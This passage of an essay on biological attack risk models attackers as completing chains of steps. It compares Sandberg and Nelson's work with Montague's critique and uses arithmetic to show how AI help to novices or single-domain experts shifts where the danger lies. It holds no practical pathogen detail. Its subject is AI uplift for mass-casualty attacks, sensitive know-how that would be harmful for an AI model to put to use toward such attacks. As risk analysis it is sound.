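Nelson had already worked on this question with Anders Sandberg. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models an attack as a chain of independent steps, all of which must succeed. Attackers' power follows a power law, with weak attackers far outnumbering powerful ones. An attacker's chance of completing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. It is low for weak attackers, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off near certainty.

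Sandberg and Nelson found that if an attack happens, the attacker is probably powerful, even though there are far more weak attackers. As the number of steps an attack requires falls, however, weak attackers can quickly become the more likely source.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose there are 1,000 weak attackers, who complete each step with probability 0.2, and one strong attacker, who completes each step with probability 0.9. With *N* steps, the expected numbers of successful attacks are:

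weak: 1,000 × 0.2ᴺ

strong: 0.9ᴺ

With six steps, the weak attackers together produce 0.06 successes and the strong one 0.53. With four steps, they produce 1.6 and the strong one 0.66. The weak group loses four-fifths of its remaining members at each step, so a long chain cancels its advantage in numbers.

An AI agent that completes two of the six steps for any attacker would have the same effect as removing those steps. The weak attackers' expected successes would rise 25-fold, while the strong attacker's would rise by less than a quarter. A developer that tested only the strong attacker would see a modest increase in expected successes and could miss that the main source of danger had changed.

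Sandberg and Nelson found that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one does most to limit attackers. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that for new organisms capable of global catastrophe, finding out how the organism would spread in the real world is vastly harder than any other step. Montague thinks nobody can calculate this from the organism's design. On this view, only a well-resourced programme could succeed, and AI wouldn't change that, because the obstacle is a lack of data.

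Montague presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson and says they concluded that weak attackers pose most of the danger. In their abstract, Sandberg and Nelson conclude nearly the opposite, so the two papers disagree less than Montague suggests. The argument also covers only new organisms with global effects. An attacker using a known pathogen could kill many people without predicting how a new one spreads.

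### The single-domain attacker's place in the dispute

Sandberg and Nelson rank attackers by a single quantity, power, which doesn't describe an attacker with expertise in only one domain well. A virologist may be strong at one step and as weak as a novice at the next. If the hardest step is in virology, they are a strong attacker who needs help with easier steps, but if it is in another field, their training may be of little use.

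Single-domain attackers are also more numerous than people who know every field, and less numerous than novices. In the earlier three-step attack, trained people completed a step with probability 0.8. Let *x* be an untrained person's chance at a step, with whatever help AI provides. Suppose the 300 would-be attackers consist of 280 novices and 20 people trained in one field each, ignoring the few who know more. If all of them tried, the expected numbers of successes would be:

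novices: 280 × *x*³

single-domain attackers: 20 × 0.8 × *x*² = 16*x*²

The two groups are equally dangerous when *x* = 16/280, or about 0.06. When *x* is 0.01, the 20 single-domain attackers are nearly six times as dangerous as the 280 novices. When AI has raised *x* to 0.5, the novices are almost nine times as dangerous as the single-domain attackers. The critics of novice trials are therefore right about weaker models and their opponents about stronger ones, even though the population is the same.

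The change needn't happen at the same time in every field. Suppose AI raises everyone's chance of success at the intrusion and finance steps to 0.9 but leaves an untrained person's chance at the laboratory step at 0.01. A biologist would then succeed with probability 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.65, and a novice or a hacker with probability 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.008. It would take 80 attackers without laboratory skills to match one biologist. There are 1,500 Americans for every biology PhD, so novices would still be the larger danger if only PhDs had the necessary skills, but biologists would be the larger danger if one American in 50 had them.
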